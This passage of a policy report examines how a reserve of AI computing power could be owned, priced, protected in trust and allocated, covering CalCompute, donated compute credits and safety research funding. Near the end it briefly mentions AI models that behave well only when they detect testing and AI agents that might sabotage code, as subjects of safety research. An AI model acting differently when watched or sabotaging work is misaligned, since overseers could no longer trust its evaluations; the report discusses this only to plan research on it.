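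Scarcity can keep the rental price of an old chip high, but it doesn't make the chip faster. On 28 November 2026, renting a B200 for an hour cost more than three times as much as renting an H100, and EconoTimes gives an even higher price, $10.85, for the B300. A promise of "a million GPU-hours" can therefore lose most of its value even if it is kept, unless the rules specify the chip or a measure of the work done.

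A reserve that never grows also holds a shrinking share of global AI computing capacity. If that capacity keeps doubling every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates, a fixed cluster's share falls to a sixteenth of its starting value in three years. The cluster could still serve a university teaching students to train small models, but probably not a team that studies the most advanced models, because those would become too large to run on it.

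### A public cluster with chips to spare

The simplest reserve is a data centre that a public body owns and deliberately never runs at full capacity. An approved user can log in and start work, and no supplier can give the chips to a higher bidder. The drawback is that the owner pays for the chips, the building and the staff even when machines are idle, and saves only some electricity.

A cluster of 1,000 H100s running day and night produces 8.76 million GPU-hours a year. If its managers keep a fifth of the chips idle, they forgo about 1.75 million of those hours. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed neocloud rentals was $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised on-demand price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The idle fifth would cost $4.8 million a year at the first price and $6.2 million at the second.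 If the cluster had B200s instead, it would cost $16.7 million at the late-November rent of $9.52 per GPU-hour.

The managers can recover some of this by filling the free chips with interruptible jobs, which stop when an entitled user needs the chips. Commercial suppliers sell such time at a discount. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out GPUs, lists regular and discounted prices for 28 November, which allow a rough estimate for the 200 reserved chips.

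| 200 chips for one year | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand price per hour | $2.65 | $11.06 |
| Interruptible price per hour | $2.20 | $5.25 |
| Rent forgone if the chips stand idle | $4.6 million | $19.4 million |
| Recovered if interruptible jobs fill every hour | $3.9 million (83%) | $9.2 million (47%) |
| Recovered if they fill 80% of hours | $3.1 million (66%) | $7.4 million (38%) |

These are one vendor's prices on one day, and they change with availability, so the percentages are only illustrative. Better figures should soon be available. In late 2026 S&P Global Energy, whose Platts unit publishes reference prices for oil and gas, announced daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips, with separate prices for on-demand and interruptible time. A public cluster might also prefer to give the spare hours to its own researchers rather than sell them.

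Under this arrangement, entitled users face a short delay. If the rules give interruptible jobs half an hour to save their work and stop, the entitled user waits half an hour, plus the time it takes to load their own software and data. The rules could instead let running jobs finish but limit each job to 24 hours. The user would then get the first chips almost at once, but a team that needed all 200 together would wait nearly a full day for the last of them. Either delay is much shorter than the three to four months that Indian founders reported waiting in the market.

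A longer wait arises when the reserved chips are already busy with other entitled users. Suppose each project needs 50 chips, so that 200 chips have room for four projects at a time, and suppose requests arrive at random and the managers turn away any that find no room. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the chance of refusal in such a system for telephone exchanges. With four places it is

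(a⁴/24) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6 + a⁴/24),

where *a* is the average number of projects that would be running at once if the managers never refused anyone. When *a* is 1, they refuse 1.5% of requests, and entitled users occupy a quarter of the reserved chips on average. When *a* is 2, refusals rise to about 10% and occupancy to 45%. When *a* is 3, the managers refuse 21% of requests although 40% of the reserved chips are free of entitled users on average.

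A reserve that can grant almost every request will therefore be mostly idle, unless interruptible jobs fill the gaps. Research is easier to schedule than telephone calls, though. A team that knows in March that it will need 50 chips in May can book them, and managers could then fill much more of the reserve without refusing anyone. An emergency reserve can't rely on advance bookings.

Some projects are too big for the reserve. The British start-up that needs 500 chips for eight weeks would take twenty weeks with only 200, so the whole reserved fifth could support only two or three such projects a year.

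An idle cluster is politically vulnerable because a finance ministry looking for savings will notice it. Filling the cluster with interruptible jobs removes that problem, but the people who run those jobs come to depend on them, and a manager who has to stop a colleague's experiment so that a stranger can start one may delay. After a few years, the reserved fifth could be reserved in name only. A written deadline for releasing the chips, with a public record of how often the managers met it, would help.

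### Replacing the chips

Unlike a fuel bank, which restocks after a withdrawal, a compute reserve has to replace its chips even if nobody has used them. If the managers of the 1,000-chip cluster bought every chip at once and replaced them all after six years, every user would be working on chips more than five years old in the last year, and the government would then face the entire bill in one budget. Replacing a third of the cluster every two years avoids both problems.

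| End of year | Chips replaced | Age of those chips | Value left, if it falls evenly over six years | Oldest chips in the cluster afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 333 | 2 years | 67% | 2 years |
| 4 | 333 | 4 years | 33% | 4 years |
| 6 | 334 | 6 years | None | 4 years |
| Every two years from year 8 | About 333 | 6 years | None | 4 years |

The staggered schedule costs more at the start. The managers replace the first two batches before the end of their useful lives, when the value left in them equals the purchase price of 333 chips, a third of the original outlay. They recover that money only if the second-hand market is healthy in those years. Mixed generations are also awkward for large projects, since a training run spread over old and new chips tends to run at the speed of the old ones. From year four the largest uniform block would be about 333 chips, enough for most academic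 work but too small for the start-up that wants 500.

In the long run the cluster would need about 167 new chips a year. The interruptible income in the H100 example would contribute roughly $18,000 to $23,000 towards each one. That is probably less than the price of a new chip with its share of the server and network, so the reserve would still need a yearly budget. A single founding donation like the one that paid for the IAEA's uranium would be enough only if the trustee invested most of it and spent the returns.

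### Claims on chips that other people own

A reserve can sign contracts that give it priority access to a cloud company's chips, without owning any hardware. The American armed forces have long had such an arrangement with airlines, called the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which they last activated in 2021 to evacuate people from Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force's Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase* describes a newer version for commercial satellites, with new contracts due in 2026.

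For a reserve, compute is more like satellite capacity than aircraft. *US has planes, boats on call for emergencies. Why not satellites?* (Albon, 2023) explains that an airline has to send physical planes, whereas a satellite company can switch capacity to the military in real time. One of Albon's interviewees describes this as having capacity "on retainer" without paying for it all the time. A cloud company could similarly reassign GPUs by stopping interruptible jobs and changing who may log in.

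Spheron's prices suggest what the retainer might cost. A company that promises to release chips at short notice can still sell them as interruptible time, so it loses the difference between the regular and interruptible prices. That difference is about $0.8 million a year for 200 H100s and about $10.2 million for 200 B200s. The company would also want some profit. For H100s, at least, first call on private chips looks much cheaper than an idle public cluster, although the reserve would still have to pay for the hours its users consumed.

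A supplier has most reason to break the contract when chips are scarce, which is when the reserve needs them. The start-up that lost its GPUs to a customer offering triple the price also had a signed agreement. If an H100 rents for $2.65 an hour, a rival offering triple gives the supplier an extra $5.30 an hour, so a smaller penalty would not deter the supplier from breaking the contract. A penalty would also help little if the supplier went bankrupt. Asianet Newsable reports that investors in 2026 were already doubting whether heavily indebted neoclouds could earn enough to pay their debts. A careful trustee would spread its contracts over several suppliers.

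Suppliers also have to want to join. Davenport's *US Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve* draws lessons from the air fleet on how to interest companies in the satellite scheme. A cloud company has little reason to accept a retainer when all its chips are already rented at full price, so a trustee would do better to sign contracts during a slump in demand.

An endowment of compute credits is easier to run. Credits are prepaid entitlements that a user can spend only on computing time from named providers. A trustee could invest a sum and buy credits each year with the returns. To provide 1.75 million H100-hours a year at $2.74 each, an endowment that pays out 4% annually would need about $120 million, which is not far below the $150 million that donors gave for the IAEA bank. No machines stand idle, and if nobody applies one year, the trustee can keep the money invested, so an endowment is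 the only one of these reserves that can be saved for later years.

A compute endowment stores buying power, which shrinks when rents rise if its credits are denominated in dollars. With the rent increases that Andreessen Horowitz reported for 2026, a credit bought in January would have paid for 26% fewer H100-hours and 62% fewer H200-hours by the autumn. A trustee might protect against this with futures, contracts that fix a price in advance. According to Spheron, the Chicago exchange CME has turned to an index of GPU rents as a basis for such contracts. But a contract tied to an index would presumably pay out cash, which doesn't get anyone computing time sooner. Unless the provider also promises to serve credit holders first, an endowment is a cash grant that users can spend in fewer places.

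A government could instead require each large provider to set aside a share of its capacity for eligible users. European countries do this with oil by obliging companies to hold emergency stocks. Even a small share could supply thousands of chips. CoreWeave passed one gigawatt of active power in the first quarter of 2026, according to the technology news site TNW (2026). One per cent of that is ten megawatts, enough for about 4,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if CoreWeave used the power for nothing else. The providers, rather than the public budget, would bear nearly all the cost of idle chips, and they would try to pass it on to their other customers.

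Such a rule would fail because providers would evade it. A provider told to give up 1% of its GPU-hours could offer its oldest chips, or only the hours after midnight, so the rule would have to specify chip types and notice periods, much as a contract would. The provider could also build its next data centre in another country. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute regulation in general could lead to such moves, which they call "regulatory flight".

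Governments can also bargain for access to computing power, as the US Army plans to do by letting private developers build data centres on its land (Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*). In March 2026 the Army conditionally selected investment firms for sites at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. A city or university with spare land and a grid connection could try the same exchange on behalf of researchers. This works best while developers are short of sites, and it gives the landowner a claim on computing power from only one building, which might not be running for years.

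### Reserves for emergencies

The nearest thing to a working compute reserve was improvised in March 2020, when American government agencies, universities and companies set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to give researchers access to supercomputers and cloud services. It grew to 43 members from many countries, with a combined capacity of more than 600 petaflops, or 600 quadrillion calculations a second. The fullest account is in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a plan for a permanent successor.

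A researcher sent in a proposal, reviewers assessed it, and the consortium matched it with a suitable machine and helped the team get started. The organisers set up this procedure within a week, largely because they borrowed the National Science Foundation's system for handling proposals. By October 2021 they had reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects, on subjects from the structure of the virus to the delivery of medical supplies. Small and medium-sized applicants can evidently get computing time quickly when the people who control the machines agree that the work is urgent.

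The agreement switched machines from other work to pandemic research, which delayed scientific projects in other fields. It also gave the staff much more work. The members had no formal agreements on intellectual property, so the consortium could support only open, publishable research, which ruled out some private work on treatments. The Council thought that earlier contact with the health and emergency agencies would have made the projects more useful to patients.

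The successor would be a standing coalition of volunteers and computer owners. Government-funded centres would receive money for extra capacity, which they would use for normal work until an emergency, when they would hand over a much larger part of their systems. The Council put the extra capacity at 20% of an agency's spending on computing resources, citing experience with similar arrangements. It estimated that an office to run the reserve would cost $2 million a year and the software to link the machines another $2 million. A separate federal body would approve activation, and the office would run at least one test exercise a year.

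This plan is the interruptible cluster on a national scale, with the same fifth of extra capacity as in the example above. Because the reserve could take far more than its fifth in a crisis, a single large project would have a better chance of fitting. The extra computing time would again come from other research, and a safety team using one of these centres for ordinary work could be among the users who have to stop.

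Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, commented on an early version of the idea. It didn't want members to be able to opt out when their machines matched a need, since a reserve guarantees very little if providers can leave when they are needed. It also warned that the emergency might disable the computers. An earthquake, for example, could close the data centre meant to help with the response.

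Five years later, the plan has produced a pilot office and some rehearsals. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, runs the office, whose members include the Army, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes a rehearsal on 21 August 2024 in which officials from across the government talked through two crisis scenarios. The latest activity on NITRD's page is a workshop in March 2025, and the page lists no computing capacity.

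### Reserves for defence

In 2026 the idea returned as a matter of national security. On 26 May Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to ask for "strategic compute". Lehane (2026) means a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that the government would control and could use to run the most advanced AI models. He argues that models improve within months while new computing capacity takes much longer to build, so the government has to secure the capacity before it knows exactly what it will run. His example is Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security work because the laboratory already had the Venado supercomputer.

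Lehane compares this with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the American government's oil stock, and concedes that there are "distinctions". The differences are considerable. The oil sits in storage until the government sells it to refiners, whereas the government would use strategic compute itself, probably every day. It would also have to keep buying new chips, because Lehane requires the compute to be "refreshable". His proposal is closer to a fleet of official vehicles than to a stockpile. The Venado example is good evidence that installed chips are useful, but not that they should be held in reserve.

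OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since it sells the models that such machines would run, and the letter promotes two of its cybersecurity offerings. A government that owned the chips would still need a licence from OpenAI or a competitor. Lehane doesn't say how large the supply would be or what it would cost, and he makes no provision for outside researchers.

In August, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington policy group, proposed a more specific plan, a Strategic Compute Reserve modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. The Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centres in advance, secure and certify them in peacetime, and convert them to classified work in a war. The group points to Operation Epic Fury, an American military campaign in which commanders used an AI system called Maven to find and prioritise targets. Over the first 38 days, it says,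 the daily volume of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, rose by 4,425% and peaked at 20 billion. If the rise ended at that peak, the starting level was only about 440 million a day, which makes the percentage less impressive. The figures still show that demand can jump suddenly, which is the best argument for capacity on call.

The Special Competitive Studies Project reports that the Pentagon has asked for nearly $30 billion in its 2027 budget to replace scattered GPU clusters with a more integrated system. The group thinks a war with China would need far more compute than this plan provides. Preparing with first-call contracts would cost less than buying enough chips for the worst case and leaving them idle.

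Certification could limit how much classified work a reserve can support. Classified machines may operate only in approved places, and the shortage of these is a bigger constraint than power. CoreWeave plans to supply computing for classified work, but TNW reports that the final agreements were still unsigned in July 2026 and that the classified part would be tiny beside the company's total capacity. In a crisis, a reserve with contracts for thousands of chips in ordinary data centres could be legally barred from using almost all of them for classified work.

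Independent safety researchers usually do not need such clearance, so a trustee could sign first-call contracts on their behalf with many more data centres. But they would need a separate claim to computing time, because neither defence proposal reserves any for them, and the civilian plan of 2021 would admit them only if their work addressed the declared emergency.

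## Who holds the reserve, and what holding it in trust requires

A trust would turn a government's promise to share computing power into a legal duty. Suppose a science ministry has promised a fifth of its computing cluster to outside researchers without setting up a trust. Two years later, the defence ministry asks for those chips, or the finance ministry cuts the electricity budget. The researchers usually can't stop either ministry, because the government owns the chips and its promise was only a policy.

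### What a trust adds to public ownership

In English and American law, a trustee controls property but must use it for other people or for a stated purpose. Garrido-Merchán describes data trusts, in which the trustee controls the pooled data and must act in the interests of the people the data concerns. A compute trustee would have the same duty to the researchers and organisations entitled to computing time.

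The trust deed, the founding document, fixes the purpose, and the trustee can't replace it with one that seems more useful. The trustee must put the beneficiaries first, so a cloud company acting as trustee could not favour its own customers. Trust property stays separate from the trustee's own, so the trustee's creditors can't claim it. Somebody outside the trust can go to court if the trustee breaks the terms.

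Who can enforce the trust depends on whom it serves. If it serves a few named people, any of them can sue. A trust for "AI safety researchers" or "universities" serves an open-ended group, so courts would probably treat it as a charity. An attorney general or a charity regulator would then enforce the terms, and a rejected applicant would usually have no right to sue. The trustee could partly address this by signing a contract with each approved user, who could then sue if the promised compute hours weren't provided. A charity can't exist to enrich private owners, so small firms might need a separate trust or have to pay full price.

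A trust also needs identifiable property, such as chips, money or enforceable contract rights. A cloud company's announcement that it will offer "up to" a certain amount of computing does not qualify, because nobody could say which computing belongs to the trust.

Other legal forms supply some of the same protections:

| Legal form | Fixed purpose | Duty to beneficiaries | Separate assets | Who can enforce the terms |
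|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Until the legislature amends it | Only if it gives users an entitlement | Only if it creates a separate fund or body | Users, if the law lets them sue |
| Charity | Yes; a change usually needs a court or regulator | To its purposes, rarely to individual users | Yes, from its founders' and donors' property | Attorney general or charity regulator |
| International body | As long as its member states agree | Whatever its rules promise | Yes, from the host state's property | Member states; national courts usually can't |
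| Contract with a cloud company | For the length of the contract | To the customer who signed | No; the supplier still owns the chips | The customer, who usually wins money rather than chips |

A legislature could combine these forms by setting up an independent charity, giving it a cluster or a cloud contract, and granting users a right to sue. A later legislature could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public, which is harder than quietly reassigning machines.

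### Who could divert the chips

A government agency has the money to build on a large scale, but it is the easiest holder to overrule, because the people who set its budget may also want its chips. Davies and Vipra treat public funding and public ownership as separate, and a government could pay for a reserve that somebody else holds.

Universities can pool their machines. The National Research Platform, an American academic network, has 82 member institutions that contribute 1,465 GPUs in 126 data centres, or about 18 GPUs each, according to Pacific Wave's *The CENIC AI Resource Powers Diverse Disciplines at CENIC Member Campuses*. No single decision could remove the whole pool, but if members keep ownership of their machines, each can withdraw them when its own professors need more compute. A safety group with no university post could also be the last to get access.

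A shared cluster can also lose capacity through neglect. *Regional Collaboration as Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a paper from CASC, an association of academic computing centres, argues that a consortium of dozens of institutions can justify facilities that one university could not. It also warns that research infrastructure is becoming harder to maintain.

A nonprofit has no ministers or shareholders who could divert its chips, but it needs donors to pay for electricity. A donor who pays next year's bills can ask for favours, even if the deed gives that donor no vote.

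An international organisation can keep its property legally separate from the host state's, as the IAEA does with its uranium in Kazakhstan. Legal separation protects chips less well than uranium, because a computing service would stop as soon as the host cut off its power or network, while uranium would stay usable in its cylinders through a year-long dispute. An international compute trustee would therefore want data centres in at least two countries.

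A company that pools other firms' chips depends on its suppliers, who can leave when their contracts expire. New owners could also change the company's purpose unless a charter or contract prevented it.

A public university looks like the most promising host for a reserve within one country, because it has technical staff and some independence from ministers. But it would need a separate board, and outsiders would need a way to enforce their right to a share. California's law favours a university host but has not yet provided the board or the means of enforcement.

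### CalCompute

State Senator Scott Wiener first proposed California's public cluster, CalCompute, in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. Wiener then included it in a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, according to a timeline from the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project.

SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium to design a computing cluster, but does not itself build one. The consortium sits inside the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which runs much of the state's administration. Under the section, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, the Secretary of GovOps appoints eight of the 14 members, four from universities and national laboratories and four technology experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints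 three from public-interest groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Members receive expenses but no pay.

CalCompute is meant to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". At a minimum, its design must foster research and innovation that benefits the public and expand access to computing. A California Assembly committee analysis described the cluster as supporting "AI research and safety testing", but the statutory section does not mention safety testing and would give a safety team no right to any of the chips.

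The law requires "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", with staff to run it and help users, but doesn't specify who must own it. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California (UC), which could then accept private donations for it. The state constitution gives UC considerable independence, so placing CalCompute there would provide some of the separation that a trust needs.

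GovOps must send the consortium's report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The report must cover the cloud infrastructure California already has, what CalCompute would cost and who might pay, how to govern it, and how to choose users and projects. It must also cover the technology workforce, the role of existing public employees, and any proposed deals with companies.

The consortium is the only body in the law with seats for labour and public-interest groups, and it dissolves as soon as it submits this report, which would be before any chips had been bought. It could use the report to recommend a permanent board, guaranteed shares and a right of appeal, but the statute doesn't require the legislature to adopt any of them.

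None of this takes effect until the legislature funds it. The UC Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that it had not done so by April 2026, and that UC's campus technology chiefs were weighing CalCompute against a regional consortium with federal funding and a cluster led by UC. At the same meeting, a technology officer from UC San Francisco favoured a partnership in which companies would build the system and UC would supply data and training for models. Such a deal would have to satisfy the "fully owned and hosted" rule.

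The state then left CalCompute out of its budget in a May review, as StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports. Without money, the officials could not appoint the 14 members. An independent group decided to form a consortium itself, and its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that GovOps "gave us their blessing". The group includes researchers from seven California universities and people from Empire AI, New York's university computing consortium. The group appears to be the UC CalCompute Coalition under a newer name.

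The group, now calling itself CalCompute, says in an appeal on the funding site Manifund that it is a nonprofit, not a government agency. It asks for about $13,700 to produce the report that SB 53 calls for: $3,700 for language models to speed up research and writing, and $10,000 for rented computing. At the mid-October price of $2.74 per H100-hour, $10,000 would rent one eight-GPU server for 19 days.

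The appeal also claims the group has "the mandate" for this work, which is doubtful because the law gives the job to 14 appointees, and neither the Speaker nor the Senate chose these authors. Their report could still be useful, and StateScoop expected it by 1 January. But if the legislature doesn't provide money until 2027, the official deadline will already have passed, and legislators would presumably have to set another.

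CalCompute's prospects improved in November 2026, when Newsom released recommendations from a panel of experts on AI safety. According to StateScoop, the panel recommended a publicly owned and operated CalCompute, where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems and evaluate safety measures. The money would come from a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, which are outside assessors of AI safety. Another new law, SB 813, sets up a framework for these organisations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding CalCompute during his campaign, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December.

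A surcharge has a large advantage over a donation because the companies paying it can't withdraw it when they dislike the research. Nobody knows how much it would raise. If developers paid $100 million a year in fees, a 10% surcharge would bring in $10 million, enough to rent about 400 H100s all year. The income would fall if developers bought fewer assessments, and the legislature could spend it on something else unless the law placed it in a protected fund.

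Paying for the cluster with the surcharge might also give safety researchers a reasonable claim to priority over the universities and community organisations that Romo's group wants to serve as well. Romo supports the panel's recommendations, but he told StateScoop that safety oversight is "such a small aspect" of a wider public need for some control over AI.

### The National Compute donation

In October 2026 a new company called National Compute planned to give the Trump administration $100 million in compute credits, according to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a Politico report. The credits were for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. The White House declined to comment.

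On 8 October the White House announced pledges worth $2.4 billion from eleven companies, including $1 billion from the chip designer Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* does not list National Compute, but it does list $100 million from a company called AMP. AMP's pledge may be the National Compute donation under another name, but neither account connects the two.

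National Compute pools chips from cloud companies and AI laboratories, and users pay for what they use or reserve capacity for larger projects. Antena 3 names the cloud companies Vultr and Crusoe among its backers, along with several universities. The company aims to assemble two gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and reports 750 megawatts allocated so far. Other firms own the chips, so National Compute could guarantee researchers access only as far as its contracts with those firms allow.

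The value of donated compute credits depends on how the donor prices them. At $2.74 an hour, $100 million buys 36.5 million H100-hours, or about 4,200 chips running for a year. At the median advertised price of $3.53, it buys 22% fewer hours. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* points out that the White House fact sheet does not explain how the companies valued their pledges, over what period they will deliver them, or how agencies will divide the credits. A donor could therefore fulfill its pledge by spreading overpriced credits over ten years.

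Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has published more detail about a programme it announced the same day. MeriTalk reports that AWS will provide "up to" $50 million in credits over three years to federal science agencies and their research partners, wording that lets it give less. Applicants must propose projects that match federal scientific priorities. AWS will apply the credits to existing contracts, which favours organisations that already buy from it.

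The government can steer the credits too. The White House leads the Genesis Mission, and more than 15 agencies have joined it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). President Trump launched the programme by executive order, which a successor could revoke. Companies may also benefit from the credits they donate. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and nonprofits in the programme's first 278 team awards. If the credits follow the same pattern, much of the donated computing could go to projects with corporate partners.

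National Compute has another conflict of interest to manage. Its network uses chips from AI laboratories, and its Grid Defense service coordinates tests of AI models for government agencies. A laboratory could therefore supply the company that helps test its models. Antena 3 reports that agencies can set their own test procedures and keep them confidential, which helps, but the laboratories decide for themselves whether to release a model after seeing the results.

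Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, told Marketplace that she believes in research that needs no "buy-in, assistance or funding" from powerful technology companies. Her own organisation depends on grants and donated cloud services.

Donors have the most control before they deliver the compute, because courts are often reluctant to enforce a promise of a gift. Even after issuing credits, a provider can usually decide when they expire, which chips they cover and how they may be used. A trustee could ask for non-cancellable credits measured in hours on a named chip, and for written permission to study the donor's own models and publish the results. Some donors would refuse, and the trustee would have to decide whether restricted compute is better than none.

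### What the trust deed should settle

The purposes need to be narrow enough to exclude other plausible uses of the compute. California agreed in June 2026 to buy Anthropic's Claude assistant for state agencies at half price, StateScoop reports. If the discount ended and the state ran its own assistant on CalCompute, that would arguably be "innovation that benefits the public", and it could use all of CalCompute's capacity. A deed could prevent this by listing the eligible kinds of research and excluding routine government services. But it should avoid naming today's technology, and should let a court or regulator approve changes when the purposes become obsolete.

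Beneficiaries will also compete with each other. If the deed ranks safety researchers above universities and universities above small firms, the firms may get nothing in a busy year. Fixed shares avoid that, and they prevent the trustee from denying one group chips to please another. To use arbitrary numbers, a deed covering 1,000 chips might guarantee 300 to safety research, 400 to universities and nonprofits, and 200 to small firms, and leave 100 to the trustee's judgement. Each group could lend out chips it wasn't using and recall them at short notice.

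A well-meaning trustee is most likely to fail at replacing hardware. For example, users might ask for more support staff, and the trustee might pay for them with money meant for new chips, leaving the cluster obsolete six years later. A separate replacement fund that the trustee may not spend on running costs would prevent this. One of Elinor Ostrom's principles is to match the rules for taking from a shared resource with the rules for contributing to it. Firms could pay into the fund, while a research group with no money might contribute software or help train other users.

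Suppliers on the board can do damage even when they mean well. A chip company's representative will sincerely believe that the reserve needs that company's chips. Someone from an AI laboratory could learn that a safety team has applied for GPU-hours to look for dangerous behaviour in the laboratory's model. Leaving the room for the vote deals with the first problem, but the laboratory's representative may already have read the application. Suppliers should therefore advise on hardware from a separate panel, without a vote or access to applications. Davies and Vipra likewise recommend insulating public compute strategies from industry lobbying. The CalCompute section has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own, although the state's general ethics laws may cover some cases.

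Counting chips doesn't show whether groups can actually use the reserve, so auditors also need to check how many hours each group requested and received, how long it waited, and how often the managers interrupted its work. Auditors also need to be independent of the trustee. At a California Senate hearing on AI auditing, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described auditors as "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, CalMatters reports. Newsom's panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them, and the same approach would suit a compute trust. Under Ostrom's principles, auditors would also be accountable to the reserve's users.

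Her principles also call for penalties that grow with the offence and for cheap, quick ways to settle disputes. A student who runs an unapproved job by mistake should get a warning, while a firm that resells its compute hours should lose access. A rejected applicant with a two-month project can't wait a year for a court ruling, so the deed could give an independent reviewer ten days to decide the appeal.

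A trust deed cannot stop a determined host government from taking the chips. In the United States, the Defense Production Act allows the president to require companies to put defence orders first, and most governments have some emergency power over property. The deed can still make seizure slower and more expensive. It could require the trustee to demand a written order, publish it where the law allows, remove users' data and claim compensation. If a government took 1,000 H100s for 90 days, users would lose 2.16 million GPU-hours, worth $5.9 million at $2.74 each.

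Money would be poor compensation for chips that a government took in a crisis if there were no others left to rent. A trustee could prepare by signing a contract for priority access to a data centre in another country, so that the most urgent projects could move there. It would have to sign before the crisis and pay every year, and that country's government might want the data centre's chips too.

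## How a reserve can guarantee compute for safety research

The trust deed in the earlier example guaranteed safety researchers 300 of a cluster's 1,000 chips. To keep that promise, the trustee would have to decide which projects count as safety research and how much compute each should get. These decisions are hard because the same experiment can make an AI system both safer and more powerful.

### How much compute safety research gets now

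The best public figure for the share of compute spent on safety research covers one company for one week. Between 13 and 20 July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its compute for AI research and development to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Of the compute used for research driven by AI systems, about 12% went to safety. Both figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post published in September to let outsiders follow what happens inside AI companies.

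The true share could be higher or lower than 6%. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which lowers the figure (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The estimate also relies on best-effort labels, so staff may have put some projects in the wrong category (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Nor does the share of compute measure the share of effort, since Anthropic says some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips (Business Today, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

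Six per cent of a large company's research compute is still a lot. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the stock-market filing that Gan cites. If half of that went to AI research, and safety work received 6 per cent of that half, as in the July week, then safety work used about $167 million of compute in three months. At the mid-October price of $2.74 per H100-hour, that sum would rent about 28,000 H100s around the clock, more than 90 times the 300 chips in the trust deed. A public reserve is therefore unlikely to add much to the total compute that goes to safety research. It could matter more by giving compute to people who do not work for AI companies and can publish results that a company might dislike.

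Companies' promises of larger shares have a poor record. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. That amount was fixed, while the company kept buying more compute. If OpenAI's compute grew only as fast as the world's, doubling every nine months, a fifth of its 2023 stock would be about 0.5% of its stock by July 2027. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this work. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get compute.

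Outside the companies, the nearest thing to a reserve is the cluster that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs for safety researchers elsewhere. The center reports supporting about 350 researchers and 109 papers. Those counts are evidence of demand, but they don't measure how long people waited or how many of the papers would have appeared anyway. The Foresight Institute, another nonprofit, offers grants, office space and local compute in San Francisco and Berlin. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, combines cash grants with cloud credits from Amazon. Programmes like these can help researchers in the short term, but they don't give anyone a right to compute in later years.

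*Just Compute*, a far more ambitious proposal on an online forum for effective altruists, would have a nonprofit raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips and give academics and other nonprofits time on them for safety research and other work that benefits society. One reader objected that applicants would be better off with cash. Another reply was that chips, unlike ordinary credits, gain value when compute becomes scarce. The proposer conceded that running a data centre was probably too much overhead, but still thought a specialised organisation would be easier to administer and to explain to donors. It could sign contracts for priority access instead of owning the chips.

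### Testing whether a project is safety research

Suppose a university team wants to find out whether AI models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. It asks the trustee for 64 H100s for three weeks, or 32,256 GPU-hours, worth about $88,000 at $2.74 each. A useful application would fit on two pages and state the question, the models to study, the chips and dates needed, and what anyone would do differently after seeing the result.

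This project clearly qualifies. Developers can't rely on a safety test if models behave well only during tests, and the project's results would help hardly anyone build a more powerful model.

A second team wants to train a model that finds mistakes in other AI systems' code. It asks for 200 H100s for eight weeks, or 268,800 GPU-hours, worth about $737,000. People can't check all the code that AI agents produce, so a good error-finder would help them catch sabotage and dangerous bugs. But a company could use the error-finder to train better programming models, by rewarding them for code in which it finds no mistakes. Better programming models would speed up AI research.

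This side effect, called a capability spillover, is common in safety research. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the method, which then helped companies turn language models into chatbots they could sell.

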